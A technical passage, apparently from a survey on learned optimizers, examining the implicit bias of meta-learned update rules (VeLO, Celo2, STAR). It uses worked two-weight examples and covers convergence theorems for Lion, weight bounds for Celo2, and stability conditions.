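A lower cap moves the end point towards that of sign descent, because only the sign of large entries then matters. Both capped rules clip gradients, but knowing this isn't enough to predict their answers on new inputs. "Clipping" can also refer to different operations. Practitioners often cap the length of the whole gradient, which would leave the end point at $(1,2)$, but an optimizer that handles each weight separately can only cap each entry.

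Sometimes a learned rule is simple enough that its implicit bias can be derived from its mechanism. The optimizer that had learned only momentum adds up past gradients with the same coefficients for every weight, so in linear regression, if it fits the data, it ends at the solution nearest its starting point, by the same argument as for gradient descent. The argument fails if an optimizer clips each weight's gradient separately or adapts its learning rate weight by weight, as most of the learned optimizers here do.

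In larger networks, researchers cannot derive the solution that training will reach even from Adam's formula, so a complete formula for VeLO would not be enough either. But they can study a rule's implicit bias without understanding its mechanism, by training many models with it and comparing the results with those of other rules.

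## Which solutions do learned rules prefer, and what sets the preference?

A test with only two variables gives the clearest view of a learned optimizer's implicit bias. Metz and colleagues took the 2020 optimizer that they had meta-trained on about 6,000 tasks and ran it on

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12\,(x-y)^2,$$

which is zero wherever $x=y$. Every point on that diagonal is a perfect solution, so the loss gives no reason to stop at one rather than another.

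The gradient is $(x-y,\;y-x)$. Its two entries sum to zero, so gradient descent never changes $x+y$. From $(3,1)$ it ends at $(2,2)$, the nearest point on the diagonal. Adam ends there too, because the two entries always have the same size. In the experiment, Adam reached the nearest solution from many different starting points. The learned optimizer also headed for the diagonal, but it kept drifting towards $(0,0)$.

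A penalty on large weights would produce the same drift. If we add $0.005\,(x^2+y^2)$ to the loss and run gradient descent from $(3,1)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are at about $(1.97,\,1.95)$ after 20 steps, practically on the diagonal. After 1,000 steps they have moved along it to about $(0.74,\,0.74)$. Weight decay in AdamW has a similar effect, but a person chooses to use it.

Such a pull towards zero can change a model's answers. In the earlier problem $w_1+2w_2=5$, gradient descent from $(3,0)$ ends at $(3.4,\,0.8)$, which gives 11 for the new input $(3,1)$. With a slight pull towards zero, the weights end close to $(1,2)$ and the answer is close to 5, wherever training starts. Losing the influence of the starting weights is harmless if they are random, but it could do damage if they come from a pretrained model.

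Metz and colleagues did not write a weight penalty into the learned optimizer. They scored it on validation loss, averaged over the inner run, and meta-training may have favored something like weight decay because small weights often help a network on unseen data. The meta-training tasks could also explain the behavior, since they included quadratic bowls and simple two-variable test functions. If many of these had their minimum near the origin, the optimizer could have learned to move toward it regardless of generalization. A second optimizer, meta-trained on the same tasks but scored on training loss, would help to separate the two explanations.

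### Overfitting with AdamW's augmentation

On a realistic task, Huang and colleagues found a difference that seems to be in the opposite direction. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, or about 80 passes over the data. Networks can memorize training images they see that many times. Data augmentation makes this harder by randomly flipping, cropping or otherwise altering each image.

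When Huang and colleagues used the augmentation that suited AdamW, networks trained with learned optimizers tended to overfit. Stronger augmentation improved the learned optimizers' validation accuracy and reduced AdamW's. From a pool of more than 20 random operations, the learned optimizers did best with six per image and the hand-designed ones with four. After this tuning, image classifiers trained with ELO's version of Celo2 beat those trained with AdamW. Because the augmentation had already been tuned, that comparison doesn't measure how much a learned optimizer overfits when the augmentation doesn't suit it.

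The result could reflect an implicit bias towards solutions that memorize more, or the learned optimizers may have reduced the training loss further in 50,000 steps. A network with a lower training loss has usually had more opportunity to overfit, whichever optimizer trained it. Weight decay also complicates the comparison, since Huang and colleagues searched only four values and the same value may not regularize two optimizers equally. Comparing networks at equal training loss, under the same augmentation, would be more informative than comparing them at equal steps.

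Not all learned optimizers overfit. In the independent test by Rezk and colleagues, VeLO had a much higher training loss than Adam on ImageNet but better validation accuracy. VeLO and Celo2 are different rules, and calling both "learned" describes only how they were produced.

The augmentation result matters when comparing optimizers. Practitioners have tuned augmentation, weight decay and training length around AdamW for years, so a standard training recipe partly compensates for AdamW's bias. If another optimizer is tested with the same recipe, its results depend on how closely it resembles AdamW as well as on how good it is.

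### What the meta-objective rewards

If the meta-objective is the final training loss, as it was for VeLO, every solution that fits the training data perfectly gets the same score. The outer loop then doesn't directly select among these solutions, and any preference is a by-product of something else, such as selection for fast training. A meta-objective that tests the trained model in some other way can give them different scores.

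Suppose the outer loop scores solutions of $w_1+2w_2=5$ after someone disturbs the inputs. Random noise with standard deviation $s$ in each input adds $s^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the expected squared error, so the best perfect fit is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Other disturbances favour other solutions:

| Disturbance in the meta-objective | What should be small | Best perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
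| Random noise of equal size in both inputs | Euclidean norm | (1, 2) |
| Worst possible shift of up to δ in each input | Sum of absolute values | (0, 2.5) |
| Worst possible shift of up to δ in total | Largest entry | (1.67, 1.67) |
| Random noise in the second input only | Second weight | (5, 0) |

The first three solutions are the end points of gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign descent. An outer loop could therefore learn any of these rules, or a different one, depending on how it tests the models. The inner loop would not need to include any perturbed inputs.

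Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise*, tried this with a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the inner loop, the optimizer trained the network on clean images. In the outer loop, they scored the network on validation images with Gaussian noise of size 0.05 added to every pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. After about 500 outer updates, the learned optimizer produced a lower loss on noisy images than Adam with a tuned learning rate. After about 600, it also beat Adam on networks that Adam had trained on noisy images, although its own networks had trained only on clean ones.

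The advantage extended to other noise levels, but above about 0.08, Adam with noisy training images did better than the learned optimizer with clean ones. When the learned optimizer also received noisy training images, it beat all the others, even though its meta-training had never included noisy images.

This experiment doesn't show that the noisy score caused the robustness. The learned optimizer could shrink weights and lower its step size over time, whereas the Adam baseline had neither weight decay nor a learning-rate schedule, as Metz and colleagues point out. They also report losses rather than accuracies. The loss on a noisy image is very high when the network is confidently wrong, so an optimizer could lower the loss by making the network less confident, without classifying more images correctly.

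Their second experiment has a better control. They meta-trained one optimizer on seven types of image corruption, including blur and contrast changes, and another on clean validation images. The first did better on shot noise, which it had seen in meta-training, and on frosted-glass blur, which it had not. But it did worse on brightness changes, which it had also seen. The paper gives conflicting accounts of fog, the other held-out corruption, but its abstract claims an improvement on only half of the held-out types. Training on corrupted images helped every optimizer far more than changing the meta-objective did. The meta-objective can therefore influence which solutions a rule reaches, but here it was a weak and unreliable way to get a specific property.

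### Rewarding flat minima

A meta-objective can also reward a property of the solution directly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize*, added a reward for flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away. In one version, they penalized the curvature of the loss at the end of the inner run. In the other, they rewarded its local entropy,

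$$G(\theta)=\log\int \exp\!\Bigl(-L(\theta')-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2\Bigr)\,d\theta',$$

which is large when many nearby weights $\theta'$ also have a low loss $L$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the influence of distant weights fades. Both terms appear only in the outer loop. The finished optimizer never measures flatness, so it has to reach flat regions using its normal inputs.

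Their argument for flatness starts from the fact that, near a minimum, the extra loss is about half the curvature times the squared distance from the best weights. If new data move the best weights by 0.5, the extra loss is 0.125 with a curvature of 1 and 0.5 with a curvature of 4. Their theorem uses this to bound the loss on a new task. The bound includes the distance between the best weights for the old and new tasks, so it is only useful if the tasks are similar. It also assumes that both tasks have the same number of weights, but the experiments moved between architectures.

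Those experiments used two existing learned optimizers, meta-trained on small MNIST networks and tested on four other small networks, three on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Adding the curvature penalty raised test accuracy by up to 31%, but it usually lowered the training loss too. In one case, the optimizer failed to train the network without the penalty, leaving accuracy at 10%, and reached over 95% with it. The penalty clearly made these optimizers more reliable, but it is much less clear whether it changed which solution they reached among equally good ones.

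Flatness is also an imperfect proxy for what a model does. In the problem $w_1+2w_2=5$, the curvature is identical at every solution, so a curvature penalty doesn't favour any of them. The ReLU neuron with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ in series fits its training example when $w_1w_2=5$, and the total curvature at a solution is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This is 26 at $(1,5)$ and 10 at $(\sqrt5,\sqrt5)$, so the penalty strongly favours the second pair, even though both pairs give the same output for every input.

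### The horizon

A rule optimized over a limited number of steps may lead to a worse solution in a longer run. Kristiansen, Sandler and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Narrowing the Focus* as short-horizon bias, which Wu and others studied in 2018.

The two-weight problem shows how this can happen even if the outer loop scores held-out data. Suppose the right answer for the new input $(3,1)$ is 5. Two rules start at $(0,0)$, one following the gradient's direction and the other using sign descent. Each moves its fastest weight by 0.1 per step and shortens the last step to land exactly on a solution.

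| Rule | Weights after 10 steps | Output for (3, 1) | Weights after 20 steps | Output for (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 4 | (1.67, 1.67) | 6.67 |

With a horizon of 10 steps, an outer loop would select sign descent, because its answer of 4 is closer to the correct answer of 5 than the gradient direction's 2.5. With a horizon of 20, it would select the gradient direction, which reaches the correct answer exactly. At 10 steps neither rule has finished fitting the training example, so the score mostly measures speed, whereas the score at 20 steps tests the solution each rule eventually reaches.

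Huang and colleagues have evidence that meta-training on long runs involves a trade-off. In ELO, which often resumes inner runs from saved states, they varied the probability of resuming. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 extended the longest inner run in meta-training from about 5,000 steps to about 91,000. The lowest probability gave the best validation loss on a small image classifier trained for 10,000 steps, but higher probabilities were better on a 124-million-parameter language model trained for about 19,000 steps. The two tests also differ in model and data, so run length may not fully explain the different results.

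Telling the rule how long the run will be could reduce the problem, because the rule can then behave differently in short and long runs. Kristiansen and colleagues did this with an optimizer for fine-tuning pretrained image classifiers. They meta-trained it on runs of 10 to 500 steps, scored it on held-out images and gave it the total number of steps and the fraction completed. They report that it worked well in runs longer than those in meta-training. Its design also limited the ways it could fail, since it could only mix the steps of two known optimizers.

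### The training tasks

In the earlier learning-rate example, the best step size depended on the mix of tasks. If the outer loop scores the rule on held-out data, the mix can also determine which solution is best. Suppose each meta-training task has hidden true weights, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and the rule gets one training example. When that example is $w_1+2w_2=5$, the average of all the true weights that could have produced it is $(1,2)$, so $(1,2)$ is the best guess under squared error. Gradient descent from zero ends at the same point.

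Now suppose the true $w_1$ is typically twice as large as the true $w_2$. The best guess becomes $(2.5,\,1.25)$. Gradient descent reaches this point if the first weight has a learning rate four times that of the second. An outer loop that could set the two rates separately would learn this ratio from the tasks. If someone later used the rule on problems without that pattern, it would still be biased towards large first weights, and nothing in the loss or the data would explain why.

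In AutoML-Zero, some of the searches with few training examples evolved rules that add random noise, which can prevent overfitting, but none of the searches with ten times as many examples did. This is some of the field's best evidence about causes, because the searches differed only in the number of examples and the researchers could read the resulting programs. However, Real and colleagues did not measure which solutions the rules with noise reached.

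Real meta-training collections have no such simple pattern. The 6,000 tasks in the 2020 study ranged from quadratic functions to language models. Such variety probably weakens any bias specific to one kind of problem, but it could strengthen a bias that helps across most of the collection, such as one towards small weights.

### Architecture and inputs

The outer loop can only select rules that the learned network can express. In the test on the diagonal, a rule that receives only gradients could not have headed for the origin. It would receive the same gradients starting from $(3,1)$ as from $(13,11)$, because $x-y$ is 2 in both cases, so it would make the same moves and end at two points still 10 apart in each coordinate. The 2020 optimizer could move differently from the two starting points because it also receives the value of each weight.

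The noise-robust optimizer's inputs had the same effect. Metz and colleagues note that it could express weight decay because it received the weight's value, and learning-rate decay because it received the time step. The recurrent optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed received only gradients. They could learn a schedule through drift in their memory, but meta-training could not have given them a preference for small weights as such.

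Whether a rule treats weights separately matters too. Consider two gradient matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Exact Muon leaves the first gradient matrix unchanged and halves every entry of the second. The top-left weight therefore moves by 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although its own gradient is 1 in both. A rule that uses only a weight's own gradient must make the same update in both cases, so it can't reproduce Muon's behaviour or, presumably, its bias.

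In ELO, the optimizer that handles each weight separately learned better from Adam than from Muon. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it lacks the matrix operations needed to imitate Muon's steps.

The architecture can also keep the bias within known limits. The optimizer of Kristiansen and colleagues calculates the steps that Adam and plain SGD would take, scales each to a standard size and mixes them. For each layer, a small network sets the proportions and the size of the combined step. In the two-weight problem, if Adam acts as sign descent, any such mixture ends on the segment between $(1,2)$ and $(1.67,\,1.67)$. The outer loop can move the solution along that segment, but not to $(5,0)$. In a deep network the mixture still combines two familiar steps, but it has no such simple limits, because the gradient changes as the weights do.

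### The outer loop's own bias

Several rules can have the same meta-objective score, just as several settings of the weights can fit the same data. The outer loop then has its own implicit bias, which the learned rule can inherit.

Take a rule with two parameters, $p$ and $q$, that makes a single step from $(0,0)$ on the problem $w_1+2w_2=5$. The output starts 5 too low, and the rule changes the weights by $5\,(p,q)$. The training loss afterwards is

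$$L(p,q)=12.5\,(p+2q-1)^2 .$$

Every rule with $p+2q=1$ is perfect by this measure. Which one the outer loop finds depends on how it searches:

| Outer loop | Learned $(p,q)$ | Where the rule takes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | (1, 2) |
| Sign descent from (0, 0) | (0.33, 0.33) | (1.67, 1.67) |
| Any gradient method from (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |

In the first two rows, the learned rule reaches the same solution that the outer optimizer would have reached by training the weights directly. The exact match is specific to such a small example, but the problem is general. Huang and colleagues meta-trained their optimizers with AdamW, and Yang and colleagues used RMSProp, so the learned rules could keep some of the bias of the hand-designed methods they are meant to replace.

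The third row shows the effect of the starting point, which matters for methods that begin by imitating an expert. The learned rule may keep some of the expert's behaviour if changing it would not reduce the loss in later meta-training. How the outer loop estimates its gradient also affects which rule is learned, since evolution strategies favour rules that still work when their parameters change a little.

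It is hard to say how large these effects are in practice. A real learned optimizer is scored on many tasks, so fewer rules tie exactly than under a single equation. But the meta-objective is so noisy that many slightly different rules are effectively tied.

### Searching for the functions a rule finds easy

Researchers can also study a rule's bias without knowing what caused it. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, developed a method for this in neuroscience, where the learner may be a brain circuit that nobody can analyse mathematically. They define a learner's bias by the functions it generalizes well from little data, and they train a second network to find such functions. The method repeats five steps:

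1. Draw some inputs at random.
2. Let a labelling network assign a number to each input. These labels define the function to be learned.
3. Reset the learner and train it on about 30 of the labelled inputs.
4. Measure the learner's error on the other inputs.
5. Adjust the labelling network so that this error falls.

With no constraint on its labels, the labelling network would give every input the same label, since a constant function is trivial to learn. Dorrell and colleagues therefore penalize the network when its labels are not spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. To find more than one easy function, they train more labelling networks and penalize each one if its function overlaps with those already found.

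One test of the method used kernel regression, which fits a linear model to fixed nonlinear features and has a bias that can be calculated from theory. For inputs on a sphere, the functions it should learn most easily are waves of the lowest frequency. The first function the method found was 99% made up of these waves, and the next ones followed in roughly the predicted order. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, the labelling network's labels matched the digit in 99% of cases, although it received no labels from people.

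A further version compares two learners by searching for a function that one generalizes well and the other poorly, minimizing the first learner's error minus the second's. In the two-weight setting, suppose both learners train on the input $(1,2)$ and are tested on $(3,1)$. If the true weights are $(1,1)$, sign descent recovers them and correctly predicts 4, while gradient descent ends at $(0.6,\,1.2)$ and predicts 3. If the true weights are $(1,2)$, gradient descent is right and sign descent is wrong. A successful search would find targets like these automatically.

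This version seems well suited to learned optimizers. One could give two copies of a small network the same starting weights and the same 30 examples, then train one with Celo2 and the other with AdamW until their training losses are equal. The labelling network could then be used to search for functions on which only the Celo2 copy generalizes, and a second search could find those on which only the AdamW copy does. Because the copies are otherwise identical, any difference would come from the optimizers and their settings. Repeating the search with several AdamW learning rates would show whether the difference is larger than tuning alone can produce.

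The search wouldn't need gradients through the learned optimizer. With animal experiments in mind, Dorrell and colleagues also trained the labelling networks by evolution, which needs only the learner's errors. On the kernel regression problem, this recovered functions of increasing frequency but missed one of the three simplest. They did not apply the method to a learned optimizer. They did use an evolution strategy that an earlier search had discovered, but only to train the labelling networks.

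Dorrell and colleagues found it hard to compare two similar learners robustly, and Celo2 and AdamW may be similar on small networks. Training on 30 examples is also unlike Celo2's meta-training tasks, so its behaviour there might be unrepresentative. For realistic inputs such as photographs, a function that separates the two optimizers could be as hard to interpret as the optimizers themselves.

### A model for the missing tests

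Researchers have compared designed optimizers more thoroughly than learned ones. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet with 11 million parameters and a transformer with 22 million, and two language models with 124 and 354 million. They kept the architecture, data and training budget the same for every optimizer, tuned each optimizer separately and repeated the runs with three random seeds. They then examined the trained models in three ways.

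In the first test, the images had 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and the text had typing errors such as missing or swapped letters. Muon had the best average result on each of the four models. It was best on every type of corruption for the transformers, but SGD was slightly ahead on blur and digital corruptions for the ResNet.

Next, they adapted the models to new tasks. They froze the image networks and trained a new output layer to recognize flowers, cars, food or satellite scenes. Muon matched or beat Adam and SGD in all eight combinations of network and task. They fine-tuned the language models on three sets of instructions, using Adam for every model so that only the original training differed. The models originally trained with Muon again had lower perplexity.

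Activity inside the transformers also spread over more directions when they were trained with Muon. Effective rank measures this spread. It is 2 if two directions share the activity equally, and 1.38 if they share it 90 to 10. Averaged over the layers of the image transformer, effective rank was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. In the smaller language model, it was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. Networks trained with Muon also separated the right answer from the closest wrong one by a wider margin in most layers. In the last layer of the image transformer, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD.

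These experiments are good evidence that the choice between Muon and Adam affects more than training speed, but they don't fully isolate implicit bias. Ruan and colleagues gave the optimizers equal budgets, so an optimizer that trains faster ends with a better model, which will usually also handle corrupted inputs better. They do compare optimizers at equal loss in their theoretical work. For a one-layer classifier in which related classes share some of their features, they prove that Muon has a larger average margin than Adam at every loss level, and a larger one than gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small. The proof assumes infinitesimal steps, no momentum and a very large number of classes.

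The same tests would work for learned optimizers, preferably with models saved at equal training loss. Comparing Celo2 with Muon would be a natural start because both use the same orthogonalization, so any difference would come largely from the learned part. To find what causes a preference, researchers would need pairs of learned optimizers that differ in only one respect, such as the meta-objective, the horizon, the tasks, the inputs or the outer optimizer.

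VeLO took far too much compute to meta-train twice, but the newer designs can be meta-trained many times. Huang and colleagues report that each of their optimizers took less than seven hours on one H100 GPU. At that rate, meta-training two versions for each of the five causes, with four random seeds per version, would take less than 280 GPU-hours. Training and testing networks with all 40 optimizers would take more compute, but the two-variable test at the start of this section would take seconds.

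## What can be proved about a rule that nobody designed?

A theorem about a learning rule covers every task that meets its assumptions, not just the tasks someone has tried in experiments. When a program search produced Lion in 2023, no theorem came with it. Later that year, a different team showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) that Lion with weight decay $\lambda$ minimizes the loss subject to the constraint that no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$ in absolute value.

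### The box around Lion's weights

Lion's update subtracts $\eta(\operatorname{sign}(c_t)+\lambda w_t)$ from the weights, where $c_t$ mixes the stored momentum with the new gradient. Rearranging it shows where the limit comes from:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{\operatorname{sign}(c_t)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Every entry of the last bracket is $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$ (unless an entry of $c_t$ is exactly zero), so the bracket is a corner of a box centred on the origin. Each step moves the weights a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the way towards a corner. Weights inside the box therefore stay inside it, and weights outside get closer to it at every step. Jiang and Zhang (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings*, note that Sfyraki and Wang have since identified Lion as a special case of stochastic Frank–Wolfe, an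 older method for constrained problems.

Chen, Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $(x_1-1.5)^2+x_2^2$, whose minimum is at $(1.5,\,0)$. With $\lambda=0.5$ the limit is 2, so the box contains the minimum and Lion can reach it. With $\lambda=1.5$ the limit is about 0.67, and the lowest loss in the box is 0.69, at $(0.67,\,0)$. They also trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda=10$. All the weights were within the limit of $\pm0.1$ after about 200 steps.

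It is harder to prove that Lion minimizes the loss inside the box, because momentum can carry the weights uphill for a while. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that never increases during training even if the loss does. Inside the box, theirs has the form

$$H(w,m) = f(w) + C\sum_i\bigl(|m_i| - \lambda\,w_i m_i\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the loss, $m$ is the momentum with its sign reversed so that it points downhill, and $C$ is a constant that depends on Lion's settings. For a weight of 1 with $\lambda=0.5$, the bracket is 0.1 if $m_i=0.2$ and 0.3 if $m_i=-0.2$. Inside the box, the bracket is never negative, and it is zero only when the momentum is zero or when the weight is at its limit and the momentum pushes it outwards. The smallest value of $H$ for given weights is therefore the loss, so minimizing $H$ amounts to minimizing the loss within the box.

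The main theorem treats training as continuous motion and replaces the sign function with a smooth one, though Chen, Liu and colleagues also analyse discrete steps. For neural networks, the theorem shows only that training approaches points where no small move within the box would lower the loss to first order, which is a weaker result than minimizing the loss.

### How fast does Lion converge?

Dong, Li and Lin (2024), in *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION*, added a rate. They measure how far the weights are from satisfying the first-order conditions of the constrained problem, using

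$$\lambda\,\langle w,\,\nabla f(w)\rangle + \lVert\nabla f(w)\rVert_1 ,$$

where the last term is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Inside the box, this quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the conditions hold. Averaged over a run of $K$ steps with $d$ weights, its expected value is at most a constant times $\sqrt d\,K^{-1/4}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many steps, as it does for SGD.

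The factor $\sqrt d$ is about 32,000 for a model with a billion weights. However, the sum of a gradient's absolute entries can be up to $\sqrt d$ times its Euclidean norm, the usual measure for SGD. The ratio was of that order in Dong and colleagues' experiments, so the two rates are comparable.

The theorem assumes that:

- the gradient changes at a limited rate as the weights move;
- the gradient from each batch is right on average and has limited variance;
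- the weights start inside the box;
- the user sets the learning rate and both averaging factors according to the planned number of steps.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because people usually keep the averaging factors at fixed defaults.

Dong and colleagues prove the same rate for the problem without a limit on the weights, if $\eta\lambda\le 1/(2K)$ and the weights start within half the limit. The decay is then so weak that the weights never reach the limit. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and weight decay of 0.1, the condition holds for at most 50,000 steps. Jiang and Zhang use nearly the same condition. They also show that a modified Lion, which computes a second gradient to reduce noise, improves the rate to $K^{-1/3}$ under a stronger smoothness assumption. At that rate, halving the bound takes 8 times as many steps.

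### What a formula makes possible

These theorems show that Lion ends at a point in the box with low loss, but there can be many such points. In the two-weight problem $w_1+2w_2=5$ with $\lambda=0.3$, the box limits each weight to an absolute value of at most 3.33. This rules out $(5,0)$ but allows the end points of gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent.

In this small case, Lion's formula is enough to determine where it ends. As in sign descent, the sign term moves both weights equally, and weight decay shrinks the difference between them at every step. If the momentum starts at zero and the steps are small, Lion therefore ends near $(1.67,\,1.67)$ from any starting point.

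Chen, Liu and colleagues' theory also covers rules that replace the sign with another function, provided that function is the gradient of a convex function. They list which problem each replacement solves. Applying three of their functions to the two-weight problem, with $\lambda=0.3$ and a small threshold $e$, gives the following end points:

| Function in place of the sign | What the rule minimizes inside the box | End point |
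|---|---|---|
| The sign itself | The loss alone | (1.67, 1.67) |
| Cap each entry at $\pm e$, then divide by $e$ | The loss plus a small penalty on squared weights | Close to (1, 2) |
| The sign, but zero for entries smaller than $e$ | The loss plus a small penalty on absolute weights | Close to (0, 2.5) |

For the last two rules, the theory limits the weights and also identifies the single solution that the added penalty selects. Someone who knows the formula can therefore predict the rule's implicit bias before training.

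The proof depends on a property that anyone can check in a formula. The sign of a number never falls as the number rises, and any function that replaces the sign must satisfy the same condition in many dimensions. A trained network may not satisfy it. For example, one of the learned optimizers that Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed took smaller steps for the largest gradients than for moderate ones, which violates the condition. That optimizer may still train well, but this proof doesn't apply to it. Testing a network on many inputs can reveal a violation but can't rule one out on untested inputs. Most learned optimizers also respond to inputs that Lion ignores, such as the current weights.

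Even with a formula, finding a Lyapunov function takes ingenuity. Chen, Liu and colleagues found theirs by working backwards from two inequalities, with some guesswork. *Toward a Systematic Understanding and Interactive Search of Lyapunov-Style Proofs in Optimization* (2026) offers software that helps by converting an existing convergence proof into a Lyapunov one. For a rule like VeLO, a theorist would first need a convergence proof to convert.

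### A bound that ignores the network

Some properties of a learned optimizer follow from the hand-designed arithmetic around the network, whatever the network has learned. Celo2 rescales each proposed step $\Delta p_t$ to a root mean square (RMS) of 1, then applies it with weight decay $\alpha$. Moudgil and colleagues do not state a bound on the weights, so the following bound is an original derivation from their update formula.

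Let $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ stand for the RMS of a tensor's entries. The RMS of a sum is at most the sum of the RMS values, so as long as $\eta\alpha\le1$,

$$\lVert p_{t+1}\rVert = \lVert(1-\eta\alpha)\,p_t-\eta\,\Delta p_t\rVert \le (1-\eta\alpha)\,\lVert p_t\rVert + \eta .$$

Subtracting $1/\alpha$ from both sides gives

$$\lVert p_{t+1}\rVert - \frac1\alpha \le (1-\eta\alpha)\left(\lVert p_t\rVert - \frac1\alpha\right).$$

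If the RMS of the weights starts below $1/\alpha$, it stays there. If it starts above, the excess shrinks by at least the factor $1-\eta\alpha$ at every step. The argument uses nothing about the data, the loss or the network's outputs, except that the outputs are finite numbers. (The published code adds a tiny constant before dividing, which makes the RMS of the step slightly less than 1. The bound still holds.)

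VeLO has no such protection, because its steps grow with the weights. If every step were 1% of a tensor's size and pointed in the same direction as the weights, the tensor would grow by a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 steps.

In the language-model tests, $\alpha$ was 0.1, so the limit on the RMS was 10. This is very loose for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, where the largest matrices in the blocks are 2,048 by 8,192 and their entries start with an RMS of about 0.014. At the peak learning rate of 0.00002, any excess over the limit would take about 500,000 steps to shrink by two thirds, but the run lasted only about 12,400 steps.

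For a run this short, adding up the learning rates gives a tighter limit. Each step can raise the RMS by at most $\eta_t$, and the learning rates add up to about 0.12 with the warm-up and decay that Moudgil and colleagues used. The RMS of such a matrix therefore can't exceed about 0.14 by the end of the run, even if the network's outputs are useless.

The bound covers only the tensors that the learned rule updates, so those updated by AdamW need a separate argument. The reinforcement learning tests used zero weight decay, so the $1/\alpha$ limit no longer applies and the only remaining bound is the sum of the learning rates.

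Small weights can still produce large activations. If every entry of a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix were 10, the matrix could stretch some inputs by a factor of 40,960. Celo2's orthogonalization gives more protection against this. If the orthogonalization were exact and every step had full rank, each step would have a spectral norm of $\sqrt{8192}\approx 90.5$, and the same argument would limit the spectral norm of the weights to about 905.

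*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen et al., 2026) proves the stronger result that Muon with weight decay minimizes the loss subject to a limit on the spectral norm of each weight matrix. The limit carries over to Celo2 approximately, because it depends only on the size of the step, but the minimization doesn't, because it depends on the step's direction. If someone reversed the sign of the learned network's output, Celo2 would tend to raise the loss, and its weights would stay within exactly the same limit.

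The bound therefore does not determine which solution the rule reaches, or whether it reaches one at all. In the two-weight problem with $\alpha=0.1$, the bound allows every solution with an RMS of up to 10, including $(5,0)$, whose RMS is 3.5. It would allow a single perfect fit, $(1,2)$, only at $\alpha\approx0.63$, and even then the derivation does not show that the rule would find it.

### When does a learned step stay stable?

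Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, asked what would stop a learned optimizer from diverging. They studied a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose minimum moves at random from step to step, as an imitation of the noise from small batches. The update combines a designed part with a learned part:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - (b\,I + P)\,g_t .$$

The term $b\,g_t$ is ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $b$, and $P$ is a matrix that the outer loop learns. Apart from the noise, each step multiplies the weights by $A = I-(bI+P)H$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Repeated multiplication by $A$ shrinks the weights towards the minimum if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, and makes them grow without bound if any is larger.

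Their theorem turns this into limits on the learned part. No eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds 1 in absolute value if

$$-b \le \lambda_{\min}(P) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\max}(P) \le \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - b ,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

With a single weight and curvature 4, $P$ is a number and the multiplier is $1-4(b+P)$. Without the designed part $b$, the weight converges only if $P$ lies between 0 and 0.5. A slightly wrong value such as $-0.1$ gives a multiplier of 1.4, and the weight diverges. Adding $b=0.2$ brings that multiplier down to 0.6, but it also makes $P=0.4$, which was stable alone, unstable, with a multiplier of $-1.4$. The stable range is now $-0.2$ to $0.3$, the same width as before. This shift helps because an untrained network usually outputs small numbers of either sign, which now fall inside the range.

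The theorem claims to cover any diagonalizable $P$ with real eigenvalues, but the proof treats $P$ as symmetric, and the difference matters. Take $b=0$ and

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&6\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $P$ are 1 and 0.5, within the limits of 0 and 1.33, yet $A$ has an eigenvalue of about 2.2 and training diverges. The result is therefore guaranteed only when $P$ is symmetric, as it usually is in designed rules of this form.

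### From the theorem to a better optimizer

Harrison and colleagues used the analysis to modify an existing learned optimizer, a network with 197 weights that runs separately on every parameter. They called the result STAR and made three main changes:

- They added a built-in descent term that combines Adam with an average of several momentums. The network controls the size of this term but cannot reverse it.
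- They divided the network's own proposal by a running measure of gradient size, as Adam does, so that its steps depend less on the curvature of the task.
- They applied strong weight decay to the optimizer's own parameters during meta-training, to keep the learned part from exceeding the upper limit.

Stability also makes meta-training easier, since the outer gradient usually explodes when the inner run does. In a test with two weights, meta-training with a well-chosen descent term found a nearly optimal rule in under 1,000 outer steps. With poorly chosen terms, it took up to 100 times as many steps or failed.

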